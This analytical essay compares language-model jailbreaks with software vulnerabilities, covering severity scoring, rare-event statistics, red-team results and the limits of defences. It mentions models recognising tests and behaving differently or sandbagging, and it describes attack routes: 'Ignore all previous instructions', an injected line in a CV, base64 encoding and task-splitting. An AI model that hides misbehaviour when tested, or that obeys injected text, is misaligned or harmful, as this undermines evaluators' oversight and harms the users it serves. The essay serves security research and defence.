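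One official told Axios that the government did not see other companies' models as national security threats, because they did not surpass the level Mythos had set. This suggests an objection to Anthropic's comparison with weaker models, since a technique that works on easy vulnerabilities might also work on hard ones that only Fable 5 can find. Amazon's examples could not rule this out, because many models may be able to find known or planted vulnerabilities. Anthropic's comparison is good evidence that the answers in the report were harmless, but weaker evidence that the technique could not produce harmful ones.

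A more direct test would be to apply the technique to vulnerabilities that other models miss and count how many Fable 5 finds. Anthropic stated that the technique exposed no capability unique to Mythos-class models, but the comparisons it published concern the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. Anthropic also said that CAISI's researchers had tested both the old and new safeguards and found them "extraordinarily strong". That is evidence against a large weakness, but it is compatible with the official's account that CAISI had wanted more changes, because safeguards can be strong overall and still need repair in one place.

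### Scoring a jailbreak's severity

Part of the dispute was about how serious the finding was, and there was no agreed scale for that. For software, many people use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which scores severity from 0 to 10. According to FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0*, its Base metrics describe qualities of a vulnerability that stay the same over time and wherever the software runs. Users can then adjust the score for current threats and their own systems.

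After the controls ended, Anthropic published a draft of a **Cyber Jailbreak Severity** scale, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and four criteria:

- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools that are already available.
- **Breadth** is how many different targets or kinds of attack the same technique works for.
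- **Ease of weaponisation** is how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker could learn the technique.

An assessor adds up the four scores to get a provisional level, which other considerations may raise but not lower. If the capability gain is zero, the assessor stops there and rates the jailbreak CJS-0. The table applies these rules to the Amazon technique, first using Anthropic's findings and then assuming the technique could also reveal vulnerabilities that no other model can find.

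| Criterion | On Anthropic's findings | If it also revealed uniquely hard vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 0, because weaker models gave the same results | Up to 4, the maximum |
| Breadth | Not needed | Above 0, because it worked on more than one vulnerability |
| Ease of weaponisation | Not needed | Lower because of the manual steps |
| Discoverability | Not needed | 0 if kept confidential, full marks once public |
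| Level | CJS-0 | Higher, depending on the total |

Almost everything depends on the first row. The scale would not have settled the dispute between Anthropic and the government, but with it both would have focused on capability gain, which they could have tested. Under the last criterion, a jailbreak's score can change after someone reports it. The Amazon technique was confidential at first, but the argument about it led people to describe it publicly.

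The Amazon technique would probably also score zero under CVSS, but for another reason. CVSS scores depend on damage to the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system, and the technique did no such damage to Anthropic's systems. A universal jailbreak might not do any either, so the most dangerous jailbreaks could score zero as well as the most trivial ones.

The two systems also treat time differently. A vulnerability's CVSS Base score does not fall as more people learn about it, but a jailbreak's capability gain can. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a severe vulnerability in a widely used logging library, which became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found the vulnerability before then, when no other tool could, the capability gain would have been large. A jailbreak that gets a model to find it today has a capability gain of zero, because every scanner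 already detects it.

This moving baseline makes sense for judging what one jailbreak adds, but it can hide a growing danger. Suppose a careless developer releases a model that will find difficult vulnerabilities for anyone who asks. Jailbreaks that get the same help from better-protected models then drop to CJS-0, even though attackers have become more capable. A low score therefore means that fixing a jailbreak would achieve little, but the capability it unlocks may still be dangerous.

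Adding up scores is reasonable if each point multiplies the risk by about the same amount. Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below, and on such a scale adding points amounts to multiplying risks. But a jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new should have zero risk however widely it is known, and its points for the other criteria would still produce a positive total. The separate rule for zero capability gain corrects this, but it also means that an assessor who raises the capability gain from 0 to 1 brings in all the other points at once. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives Anthropic's examples of the two extremes. A publicly shared prompt that disables safety behaviour across many kinds of attack is CJS-4, and a harmless SQL injection example of the sort found in common tutorials is CJS-0.

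The draft leaves out where people use the model. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* points out that the same jailbreak is far more dangerous in an agent that controls a company's live systems than in a customer service chatbot. CVSS lets users adjust scores for their own circumstances, but Resilient Cyber says most organisations never do. It also cites research that found using CVSS severity alone to decide what to fix was no better than choosing at random. A developer that ranked jailbreaks only by their CJS level could make the same mistake.

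Companies would also have a reason to score jailbreaks of their own models leniently. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* reports that developers listen to outside testers but dispute the severity of their findings and decide alone when to fix them. Adam Gleave, a co-author, leads FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for many developers. Resilient Cyber would prefer that an independent body maintain the scale, such as OWASP, a non-profit that is already developing a broader scoring system for AI vulnerabilities. Such a body would also need access to the models, because it could not score capability gain without testing what a jailbreak unblocks.

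## Whether the statistics of rare faults apply to prompts

According to premise 4, language models resemble software in that many of their flaws are individually rare and the search for flaws is larger and more varied after release than before. The statistics behind this claim rest on the assumptions that testers can tell one fault from another, that an input either triggers a fault or does not, and that a program behaves the same way in a test as in use. Some of these assumptions fail for prompts, but the effect of scale is almost the same.

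### One query in ten million

Suppose a model gives a certain harmful answer to one query in ten million, at random.

| Queries | Expected harmful answers | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.0001 | 0.01% |
| 100,000 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 10 million | 1 | 63% |
| 1 billion | 100 | almost 100% |

If a model shows a behaviour once in every 10 million queries on average, a test of 100,000 queries has a 99% chance of missing it, but a billion queries would produce it about 100 times. A developer would need 30 million test queries for a 95% chance of seeing it. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) puts the size of an evaluation at hundreds to thousands of queries and the use of deployed models at billions a day. In the earlier software example, a year of use was 36,500 times as long as the test. A single day's use of a language model can be a million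 times as large as an evaluation, although developers also run automated attacks with many more queries.

### Forecasting from near misses

A software tester who sees no failures often learns nothing about how close the program came to failing. For example, testing Heartbeat messages with the correct length did not reveal that a false length would leak memory. A language model gives testers more information, because the same prompt can get a refusal 9,999 times and a harmful answer once. Jones and colleagues call the chance of a harmful answer the prompt's **elicitation probability**. Testers can measure it by running a prompt many times. For one specific answer, they can calculate it with less computation from the probabilities the model assigns to each piece of the answer's text.

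The highest elicitation probabilities rise in a regular way as the number of prompts grows. If Q(n) is the level that one prompt in n exceeds, then for large n it roughly follows

−log Q(n) = c × n^(−k),

where c and k are constants. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest members of a sample, allows three general forms for such a pattern, and Jones and colleagues argue for the one that leads to this formula. They estimate the constants from the ten highest probabilities in a test.

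In an invented example, the worst of 100 prompts has a 10⁻⁴ chance of getting a harmful answer, and the worst of 1,000 has a 10⁻³ chance. The exponent has shrunk in size from 4 to 3, or by a quarter, so the formula shrinks it by a quarter of its current size for each further tenfold increase in the number of prompts.

| Prompts | Highest elicitation probability |
|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 0.01% |
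| 1,000 (measured) | 0.1% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 0.6% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 2% |
| 1 million (forecast) | 5% |

To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used between 100 and 1,000 of the prompts to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. They did this for two Claude models and for a version of each from before safety training. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 prompts to forecast 90,000.

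The forecasts were wrong by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the other 28% must have been wrong by a typical factor of at least 3,000. But only 34% of the forecasts were too low, which is the more dangerous kind of error, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the prompts.

Most of these forecasts estimated the probability of one fixed sentence, but a model can give the same dangerous information with many wordings. In a smaller experiment with complete answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the method correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the worst prompt would succeed in more than half of attempts.

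The method also worked for propensities. Jones and colleagues gave a model up to 100,000 sets of standing instructions, such as acting as a medical or sales assistant, and asked it multiple-choice questions about gaining power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. Their forecasts of the model's highest chance of choosing the harmful option were off by five percentage points on average. A model may behave differently when it can act than when it answers multiple-choice questions.

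These forecasts account for the difference in scale between testing and use, but not for a change in operational profile, because they assume that prompts in use come from the same distribution as the test prompts. They also assume that attackers do not adapt to the model's answers. The forecasts covered increases of at most three orders of magnitude, while going from a thousand test prompts to a billion queries would be an increase of six.

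### When someone keeps trying

Each attempt to get a harmful answer from a model succeeds only with some probability, so a test result means little without the number of attempts. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines attackers who repeat a harmful request until they get an answer. If every request had the same chance of success and half of them succeeded within 100 attempts, 99.9% would succeed within 1,000. In practice some requests are much harder than others, so the share of requests that have never succeeded falls more slowly.

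Feng and colleagues represent these differences with a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. It follows that the share of requests that have never succeeded after N attempts falls roughly in proportion to N^(−α), where α depends on how many requests are nearly impossible. A tester who has made n attempts at each request can therefore estimate

share successful after N = 1 − (1 − share successful after n) × (n/N)^α.

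If half of the requests have succeeded after 100 attempts, the forecast is that 84% will have succeeded after 1,000 attempts when α is 0.5, and 60% when α is 0.1. The share of requests that have not yet succeeded falls slowly for the same reason that Adams's mainframes improved slowly.

Feng and colleagues used 100 attempts per request to predict the success rate at 1,000, with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method. (Their introduction gives the error as 1.25.) They also found that one attack on GPT-4.1-mini succeeded less often than another on the first attempt but more often by the fifteenth. A developer that tested each request once could therefore misjudge which attack was more dangerous. Each value of α applies only to one combination of attack, model, set of requests and way of judging the answers.

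Some harmful outputs are so rare that testers would almost never see one by repeating a prompt. If a prompt has a one in a billion chance of leading an AI agent to delete a database, testers would need a billion runs to expect a single case. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, instead alter a copy of the model so that the event becomes common. They then correct for the alteration by giving each output a weight equal to its probability in the original divided by its probability in the copy. If the event occurs in a tenth of the copy's runs and each such output is 100 million times as likely in the copy as in the original, the estimate is

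0.1 × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁻⁹.

The estimate can be badly wrong if the event can happen in ways that the altered copy rarely produces. In the experiments that were easiest to check, the method used less than 1/800 of the computing that plain repetition would need for events rarer than one in ten million. The two models had about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and the events were simple enough to have known probabilities. Testers must also define the event in advance, so the method can measure a danger they have thought of but cannot identify others.

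### When two prompts are the same jailbreak

The Good–Turing estimate depends on how many kinds of discovery have appeared exactly once, so someone must decide which discoveries are of the same kind. In software, two discoveries usually count as the same kind if one repair fixes both. Heartbeat messages with stated lengths of 65,535 and 60,000 bytes exploit the same vulnerability, because one missing check allows both. There is seldom such a rule for grouping jailbreaks.

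The table shows how the answer could change for an invented set of 1,000 reports of successful jailbreaks.

| Two reports count as the same jailbreak if they share | Distinct jailbreaks | Seen exactly once | Estimated chance that the next is new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact wording | 950 | 920 | 92% |
| The same combination of techniques | 200 | 120 | 12% |
| The same main technique | 25 | 4 | 0.4% |
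| The same safeguard that failed | 3 | 0 | 0% |

From the same set of reports, a developer could conclude that the search had barely begun or that it was complete. Which conclusion it draws should depend on what it can block. The 92% figure applies if a repair blocks only the exact wording, and the 0.4% figure applies if it blocks a whole technique. But a developer may not know how much a repair will block until after trying it.

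Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, found the same problem with data from wearable sensors. They define **blind-spot mass** as the total probability of situations with fewer than a chosen number of examples in a dataset. Sorting 1,533 short recordings by activity alone gave 14 kinds of situation. Adding the tilt of the sensor gave 44, and adding the intensity of movement gave 78. The blind-spot mass rose each time, although the recordings were the same. With a still finer division and a minimum of five examples, it reached about 95%. Hospital records gave a similar figure.

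Pal and colleagues treat the result from a coarse division as a lower limit on the true figure. That would be right if the finer distinctions affected how well the system worked. But if situations are divided so finely that every recording is unique, the blind-spot mass will approach 100% however good the system is. Sorting jailbreaks by their exact wording has the same problem.

The non-profit FAR.AI faced this problem when it compared four models in July 2026. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) assembled jailbreaks from 67 building blocks, which allow more than 100 million combinations. They tried 1,000 random combinations and 500 expert-guided ones. A combination counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in one of five fields, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks.

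Of the random combinations, 63 were universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5. If the sample was representative, more than six million of the possible combinations would work, but it would make little sense to say that Grok 4.5 had six million flaws. Timm and colleagues therefore discount jailbreaks that share building blocks when they estimate an attacker's costs. By their formula, m equally effective jailbreaks count as

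m/(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

distinct ones, where ρ is the average overlap between two of them. Ten jailbreaks with nothing in common count as ten, and ten with an overlap of one half count as 1.8. This is more sensible than the raw total, but it still depends on the choice of building blocks. Two jailbreaks with no parts in common may exploit the same weakness.

Neither the random nor the expert-guided combinations included a universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. All 1,000 random combinations failed, which by the rule of three supports the claim that less than 0.3% of the pool works against either model. The number that work could still be anywhere from zero to about 300,000.

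The results also show that a random sample may be a poor guide to how often a skilled attacker succeeds. Of the random combinations, 6.3% were universal jailbreaks against Grok 4.5, compared with 77% of the expert-guided ones. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 1.8% and 46%. Both kinds of combination did best in the same fields, so the experts seem to have exploited the same weaknesses much more efficiently.

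### Effort until the first success

Testers can avoid counting jailbreaks by choosing a fixed list of harmful tasks and recording how much effort success at each one takes. *Helpful to a Fault* (Talokar, Tarun and colleagues, 2026) did this for AI agents, using 44 harmful tasks, each worded in four ways. An automated attacker tried up to ten strategies per task, each a conversation of up to ten turns. The **discovery curve** shows the share of tasks at which the attacker has succeeded after one strategy, two strategies and so on.

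If ten strategies fail on a task, an eleventh might still work, so Talokar and colleagues record the task as having resisted at least ten. Ablon and Bogart did the same with exploits that were still secret when their study ended. Talokar and colleagues summarise a model's curve by adding up the share of tasks it has failed after each strategy. A model that fails on 30% of tasks at the first strategy and on no more afterwards scores 10 × 0.3 = 3. A model that reaches 30% only at the tenth strategy scores 0.3, although both models end up failing on 30% of tasks.

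The attacker succeeded at 83% to 87% of tasks with the open model Qwen3-Next, depending on whether the prompts named the tools to use, and at 26% to 32% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Both models date from 2025. The researchers also scored how much of each harmful task an agent completed. For all five models they tested, going from five strategies to ten raised the average score by only three to five points out of 100. Fuzzing shows similar diminishing returns and has the same limitation. One model wrote all the strategies, so a flattening curve may show only that this model was producing few new ones.

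### How long experts need to find a universal jailbreak

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, measures effort in hours of expert work. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, compares two leading models released six months apart. Experts needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for requests about biological misuse in the earlier model, because an attack that was already public worked on it. For the later model they had to develop a new attack, which took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long.

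One search per model is very little data, but luck alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference. If the two models had been equally hard to break and experts found jailbreaks at a constant average rate, the chance that the second search would take at least 42 times as long as the first would be 1/43, or about 2%. However, the Institute had tested more than 30 systems by then and may have chosen this pair because the difference was so large. It does not name the models or say whether they came from the same developer.

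In other comparisons, the time varies as much between subjects and developers as between dates. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies, who leads this work at the Institute, gave the times for biological misuse and for other harmful requests to the same model. The table adds a figure for GPT-5.5 that The Decoder reported in 2026.

| What the Institute's experts attacked | Time to a universal jailbreak |
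|---|---|
| Earlier model, biological misuse | 10 minutes |
| Model released six months later, biological misuse | Over 7 hours |
| One model, biological misuse | About 5 hours |
| The same model, other harmful requests | About 10 minutes |
| Recent models from different developers | From about 30 minutes to about 5 hours |
| GPT-5.5, cyberattacks | 6 hours |

The six-hour figure for GPT-5.5 and the earlier seven-hour figure concern different kinds of request, so they do not show that safeguards had become slightly weaker. OpenAI changed its safeguards after the GPT-5.5 test, but the Institute could not verify the final version. According to the security vendor Penligent, which cites OpenAI's system card, the Institute found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round of testing before GPT-5.6 launched, some within hours. OpenAI said it had blocked the specific attacks, but the Institute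 expected further testing to find similar ones.

By December 2025 the Institute had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested. That record seems to have ended with Claude Fable 5, which the Institute and other testers attacked before its launch in June 2026 without finding one. If they spent 3,000 hours in total and each hour was an independent attempt, the rule of three would put the average time to find one at no less than 1,000 hours, with 95% confidence. Testers who share methods get less information from each hour, so the real minimum would be below 1,000 hours.

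The Institute may not be able to update these figures for the newest models. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, cites reports that the Institute will not get access to test them.

Davies calls attack time "a pretty rough metric", and it depends on the attackers as much as on the model. Once someone publishes an attack, a search that took seven hours may take minutes. The Institute's experts have also developed more sophisticated attacks as defences improved. Better safeguards seem to come mainly from developers' investment in them, since in a public competition general ability explained only about 10% of the variation in models' resistance to attack.

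Timm and colleagues measured how much it costs to find a universal jailbreak by random search. The average was $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. For Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, they estimate with 95% confidence that finding a universal jailbreak in a given field would cost at least $14,200. This estimate assumes that the attacker draws from the same pool of combinations and doesn't adapt to the model's answers, so it doesn't indicate what the Institute's experts would need.

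GPT-5.6 is good evidence that the variety of a search matters for language models too. OpenAI reports that it spent more than 700,000 processor-hours searching automatically for universal jailbreaks. FAR.AI tried 1,500 combinations and found no universal jailbreaks, but the Institute's experts found several before the launch. The three groups may have tested different versions of the safeguards, so the comparison is not exact.

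### Searching in ordinary language

Finding a vulnerability in a program usually takes technical skill or special tools, but anyone who can write a message can try to get a harmful answer from a language model. Ordinary use of OpenSSL never exposed Heartbleed, whereas a model's ordinary users can unintentionally do what an attacker would do when they rephrase a question or ask it again.

Timm and colleagues tested the simplest form of this by repeating 180 technically detailed harmful requests ten times each, with no jailbreak. Grok 4.5 answered 15 of them at least once, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered one each, and Fable 5 answered none. The single cases for GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro could be mistakes by the automated grader, which marked 2.3% of unsuccessful answers as successful when the researchers checked it against human judgements.

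Testers can often recognise a software failure because the program crashes, but a person or an automated grader has to judge whether an answer is harmful. Grading mistakes matter more when the harmful behaviour is rare. If a grader wrongly flagged only one answer in 100,000, a billion queries would produce 10,000 false alarms along with the 100 real cases of a behaviour that occurs once in ten million queries.

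People can also search for faults in their own language. Earlier studies of chatbots found that safeguards were weaker in languages with less training data, but Talokar and colleagues found no consistent effect for agents in six languages other than English. Gemini 3 Flash was easier to jailbreak in Urdu than in English, but Qwen3-Next was harder to jailbreak in Telugu.

Low technical barriers let many more people search for prompts that break a model, though not necessarily many who can break a well-protected one. Experts at the UK AI Security Institute took seven hours to develop one attack, and the institute expects that a novice would need far longer to develop a similar one. Unskilled users matter most where safeguards are weak, or where they can copy a prompt that a skilled person has published.

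### Models that recognise a test

All of these estimates assume that a model responds to a prompt in a test as it would in real use. An ordinary program behaves the same in both unless someone builds it to detect tests, as Volkswagen did with software that reduced its diesel cars' emissions during official checks. A language model may learn to distinguish tests from real use without anyone intending it.

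The UK AI Security Institute used an automated monitor to look for **sandbagging**, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability, in more than 2,700 records of its tests. It found no model that reasoned about sandbagging, but in a few cases models noticed that they were being evaluated and acted differently. The Institute also cites earlier research in which models could sometimes tell a test from real use.

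Suppose a model misbehaves in one real task in 1,000, but recognises 99% of tests and behaves well in those. Testers will see misbehaviour in only one test in 100,000. If they run 10,000 tests, they have a 90% chance of seeing none, and the rule of three will support a rate below 0.03% although the true rate is 0.1%. If they run a million tests, they will see about ten failures and estimate a rate of 0.001%, which is 100 times too low. More testing makes it easier to find rare behaviour, but it does not correct this error. Test recognition is a real difference from software, but it strengthens the argument's conclusion because it makes a pass weaker evidence than rarity alone would.

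Testers can reduce the problem by making tests more like real use, for example by basing them on past conversations. They can also check a model's written reasoning or internal activity for signs that it recognizes a test. However, when the Institute instructed models to underperform, both checks were less accurate on a larger model with a more complex task. The Institute's search of 2,700 records could also have missed sandbagging that a model never put into words.

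Tests of propensities and dangerous capabilities are the most prone to this error, because they depend on the model showing what it would do or can do. Jailbreak tests are less prone to it, because if an expert gets a harmful answer during a test, an attacker who sends the same prompt to the same system will probably get one too.

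## Fixing, monitoring and withdrawing a model compared with a program

The harm a flaw does after someone finds it depends on how quickly and completely the developer can respond. A jailbreak is usually harder to fix than a software vulnerability. But a company that runs a model on its own computers can limit the damage in ways that most vendors of installed software cannot.

### What a repair changes

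A programmer who reads the Heartbleed patch can see that it blocks every message that overstates its length, including messages nobody has ever sent, and doesn't affect messages that state their length correctly. Many patches are less clear-cut, and some introduce new faults, but developers can usually identify the faulty lines and test their replacements.

A language model has no faulty line of code to correct. The developer can train the model on examples of an attack so that it learns to refuse, or train a classifier to recognise such requests. Either way, the developer supplies examples and hopes the effect extends to similar prompts. It can check this only by trying more prompts, so the repair is as hard to test as the original safeguard. For example, the new Fable 5 classifier's 99% success rate applies only to the technique that Amazon reported, not to others with the same effect.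 A repair may also block harmless requests, as this classifier did.

Some jailbreaks may have no quick fix. Under Anthropic's draft severity scale, assessors can raise a jailbreak's level if it exploits a fundamental capability that would take a long time to patch. CSET says that because data, rather than a programmer's logic, shapes machine learning systems, their vulnerabilities are often harder to identify precisely, although they can be easy to exploit.

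Williams-King, Le and colleagues (2025) argue in *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* that developers patch the attacks they have seen but leave models open to many similar ones. Their best example involves the system prompt, the standing instructions that a company places before the user's text. From September 2022 to July 2024, users could override the system prompt of OpenAI's leading models by writing "Ignore all previous instructions". OpenAI then introduced a defence meant to make its models prioritise the system prompt, but people kept finding jailbreaks that exploit the same weakness.

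This phrase survived for twenty-two months even though it was so well known that people used it for jokes, such as making automated social media accounts draw horses. The average open-source vulnerability lasts longer, at four years, but it is hidden for most of that time. The phrase's survival suggests that the attack was hard to repair, or that OpenAI did not consider it urgent.

### Why prompt injection is not SQL injection

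Gaynor's team removed thousands of SQL injection flaws from an old web application in a week or two by changing how it sent commands to its database. If developers could make a similar change to language models, they could stop fixing jailbreaks one by one.

The nearest counterpart in language models is **prompt injection**, in which a model follows instructions in text that an application should treat as data. Suppose a recruiter's software uses a model to score job applications, and an applicant hides a sentence in a CV telling the model to ignore its instructions and approve the candidate. If the model follows that sentence, the applicant has given it a command without access to the system.

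*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, warns against treating the two problems as the same. Its author, David C, is a technical director at the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cybersecurity agency. A database engine carries out instructions, and it stores or looks up data. A programmer can therefore use a parameterised query, which sends the command and the user's text separately, so that the engine cannot run anything the user types as a command.

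A language model receives a recruiter's instruction and an applicant's CV as one sequence of text and predicts what comes next. Developers can mark the CV as data, train the model to give less weight to instructions inside it, or try to detect attacks. These measures make prompt injection less likely to work, but the model does not enforce the distinction between instructions and data. David C concludes that developers may never be able to eliminate prompt injection the way they can eliminate SQL injection.

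Williams-King and colleagues reach a similar diagnosis by comparing the problem with memory corruption, in which attackers exploit a program's failure to keep its users' data apart from its own. They note that decades of defences for languages such as C and C++ have not ended these attacks, and that the lasting remedies are memory-safe languages and mathematical proof. They want developers to design models for safety from the start instead of adding safety after the main training.

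Williams-King and colleagues cite NASA, which spends about $30 million a year on a program of 400,000 lines and achieves 0.01 bugs per thousand lines. That is about four bugs in total, compared with 6,000 to 20,000 in an average professional program of that size. It is much less clear what similar reliability would require of a model. NASA's engineers can say what a spacecraft's software must do, but nobody has an equally exact statement of which requests a general-purpose assistant should refuse, so there is no complete specification against which to prove a model correct. Proofs look more promising for narrow requirements, such as never sending money without a person's approval.

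David C recommends limiting what a deceived model can do. One simple rule, from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, is that a model reading someone's text should have no more privileges than that person. A stranger can't forward a company's files, so an assistant reading a stranger's email shouldn't be able to either. An instruction hidden in the email may still fool the model, but ordinary code stops the model from acting on it.

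This design prevents a class of consequences but does not fix the flaw. It also makes the assistant less useful, since people often want it to act on the messages it reads. It gives little protection against a user who jailbreaks a model to obtain dangerous instructions, because the text itself is the harmful output and the attacker is the person the model is supposed to serve.

### What a filter cannot tell apart

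Filters are the main remaining defence against such users, but better training cannot remove all of their limits. Suppose 1,000 people send a model the same request for an exploit, word for word, and ten of them are criminals. A filter that checks only the text must either block all 1,000 requests, including those from 990 honest people, or allow them all, including those from the ten criminals.

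In its rules for Fable 5, Anthropic says that legitimate and harmful uses of high-risk work, such as writing exploits, differ in who is doing the work and with what authorisation. It therefore expects to block such requests until it has better ways to restrict access to people it knows to be trustworthy. The solution is to collect more information about the user, because the prompt does not contain enough.

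An attacker can also divide a harmful task into questions that each look harmless and ask them in separate conversations. A filter that checks one conversation at a time would flag none of them. The developer would need to connect the conversations, which is difficult if they come from different accounts.

Encoding can also hide harmful content from a classifier, which is usually smaller than the model it protects and may be unable to decode a message that the model can. Williams-King and colleagues mention that requests written in base64, which represents data as letters, digits and a few symbols, got past the safety training of earlier models. A developer can block anything its classifier can't read, but some people have good reasons to send such text. It could instead use a classifier as capable as the model, but this would take much more computing power.

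David C warns against filters that look for known bad phrases, because an attacker can rephrase an attack in infinitely many ways. This argument applies less to a classifier that responds to meaning. The Heartbleed patch blocks a vast number of malicious messages with one comparison, so the number of possible attacks matters less than how many of them each repair blocks.

### Whether jailbreaks run out

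The same quantity largely determines whether jailbreaks run out. Suppose an attack has a great many variants, and each time someone reports one, the developer's repair blocks a fixed share of those that still work. The table shows how many variants remain.

| Share of working variants that each repair blocks | Still working after 10 repairs | Still working after 100 repairs |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | almost 0 |
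| 10% | 35% | 0.003% |
| 1% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.01% | 99.9% | 99% |

Jailbreaks run out faster than vulnerabilities do in most software if each repair covers half of the remaining variants, but repairs that cover little more than the reported wording will hardly hinder attackers.

Experts disagree about how well defences work beyond the attacks they were designed to stop. Williams-King and colleagues cite a comparison of nine attacks and four defences that found the defences "generally ineffective", and conclude that defences do not extend well to other kinds of attack. Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the research programme MATS, and Gleave write that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing only a few examples. Both could be right, because the methods and models they describe date from different years.

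0DIN, which runs a bug bounty for AI systems, tests its catalogue of known jailbreaks on new models. It found that 130 worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. The Fable 5 figure is a minimum because 0DIN had to stop testing when Anthropic suspended access to the model, and it expects researchers to find more. 0DIN has a commercial reason to emphasise how many jailbreaks exist.

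The fall from 130 to 11 is probably too large for the shorter test alone to explain, so known attacks that work on Anthropic's models do seem to be running out. But this is true of only one search method, as when a fuzzer no longer finds anything in Firefox. Testing old jailbreaks doesn't measure how many new ones a skilled person could invent. A developer also has to retest old attacks on each new model, because it may respond differently from its predecessor.

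Better evidence about new attacks comes from people who searched for them. In a trial that VentureBeat described in early 2025, nearly 185 people spent about 3,000 hours over two months attacking a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet protected by Anthropic's classifiers. Anthropic offered $15,000 for a single jailbreak that would make the model answer ten forbidden questions, and nobody found one. It then opened a similar challenge to the public. According to HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*, 339 people took part between 3 and 10 February 2025 and exchanged more than 300,000 messages with the model. Four teams earned $55,000 in total, and one of them passed all eight levels with a universal jailbreak.

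These trials fit the pattern from software, in which a larger search finds what a smaller one missed, but they also show that the classifiers made attacks expensive. Williams-King and colleagues wrote that bloggers could maintain lists of working jailbreaks, and predicted that attackers would keep winning until developers adopted more principled defences. Layered classifiers are not principled in their sense, since they guarantee nothing and developers add them to a finished model. But Williams-King and colleagues also draw the lesson from computer security that defenders fall behind when attacks cost much less than defences, and classifiers have begun to narrow that gap. FAR.AI's estimated cost of breaking a model by random search was also far higher for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol than for Grok 4.5.

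### Updating, watching and banning

Most people use the strongest models through the developer's own servers. When the developer changes a safeguard there, every user gets the change at once, without the delay that attackers exploit in installed software. A developer can also withdraw a hosted model, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 within hours of the government's order. OpenSSL's developers could not switch off the servers running the faulty code.

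These advantages come from hosting rather than from AI, since a company that runs a webmail service can also repair it for everyone overnight. But much of the evidence about long-lived vulnerabilities and slow patching comes from software that people install themselves, so a known flaw would last less time in a hosted model than that evidence suggests.

The company can also record what users ask. David C advises developers to log a model's inputs, outputs and use of tools, because attackers usually have to refine an attack and their failed attempts may reveal them.

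A short calculation shows how much this can matter. Let s be the chance that an attempt gets past the safeguards and b the chance that a failed attempt leads the company to ban the account. If attempts are independent, the attacker's chance of succeeding before a ban is

s/(s + (1 − s)b).

| Chance that an attempt succeeds | Chance that a failed attempt leads to a ban | Chance of success before a ban |
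|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | 100% |
| 1% | 1% | 50% |
| 1% | 10% | 9% |

Without bans, a safeguard that stops 99% of attempts only delays a patient attacker. If each failure carried a 10% chance of a ban, the attacker would need about 11 accounts on average to succeed, which would seriously hinder most individuals but only inconvenience a criminal group. Bans help less if accounts are cheap, or if honest users trigger so many blocks that the company can't tell them apart from attackers. Fable 5's wide safety margin makes the second problem worse.

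Anthropic's plan for Fable 5 relies on speed as well as on strong classifiers. The company aims to find major jailbreaks before malicious users do, and it was setting up a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are using against power grids, Anthropic promises to start on temporary measures as soon as it has confirmed the severity. These measures would not undo the harm from answers that attackers have already received. Patching a server at least stops further theft from it, but someone who has obtained instructions for a weapon from a model still has them after the company repairs the model.

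### Models that nobody can recall

A developer gives up all of these controls if it publishes a model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone with suitable computers can then download the weights and run the model, and the developer cannot update users' copies, see what they ask or ban them.

Open-weight models resemble old software that no longer receives patches, but they are harder to protect in one respect. The owner of a vulnerable server normally wants it repaired, because the owner is at risk. Someone who uses an open model to plan attacks benefits from its weak safeguards and would refuse an improved version. That person can also train the model further to remove whatever safeguards it has.

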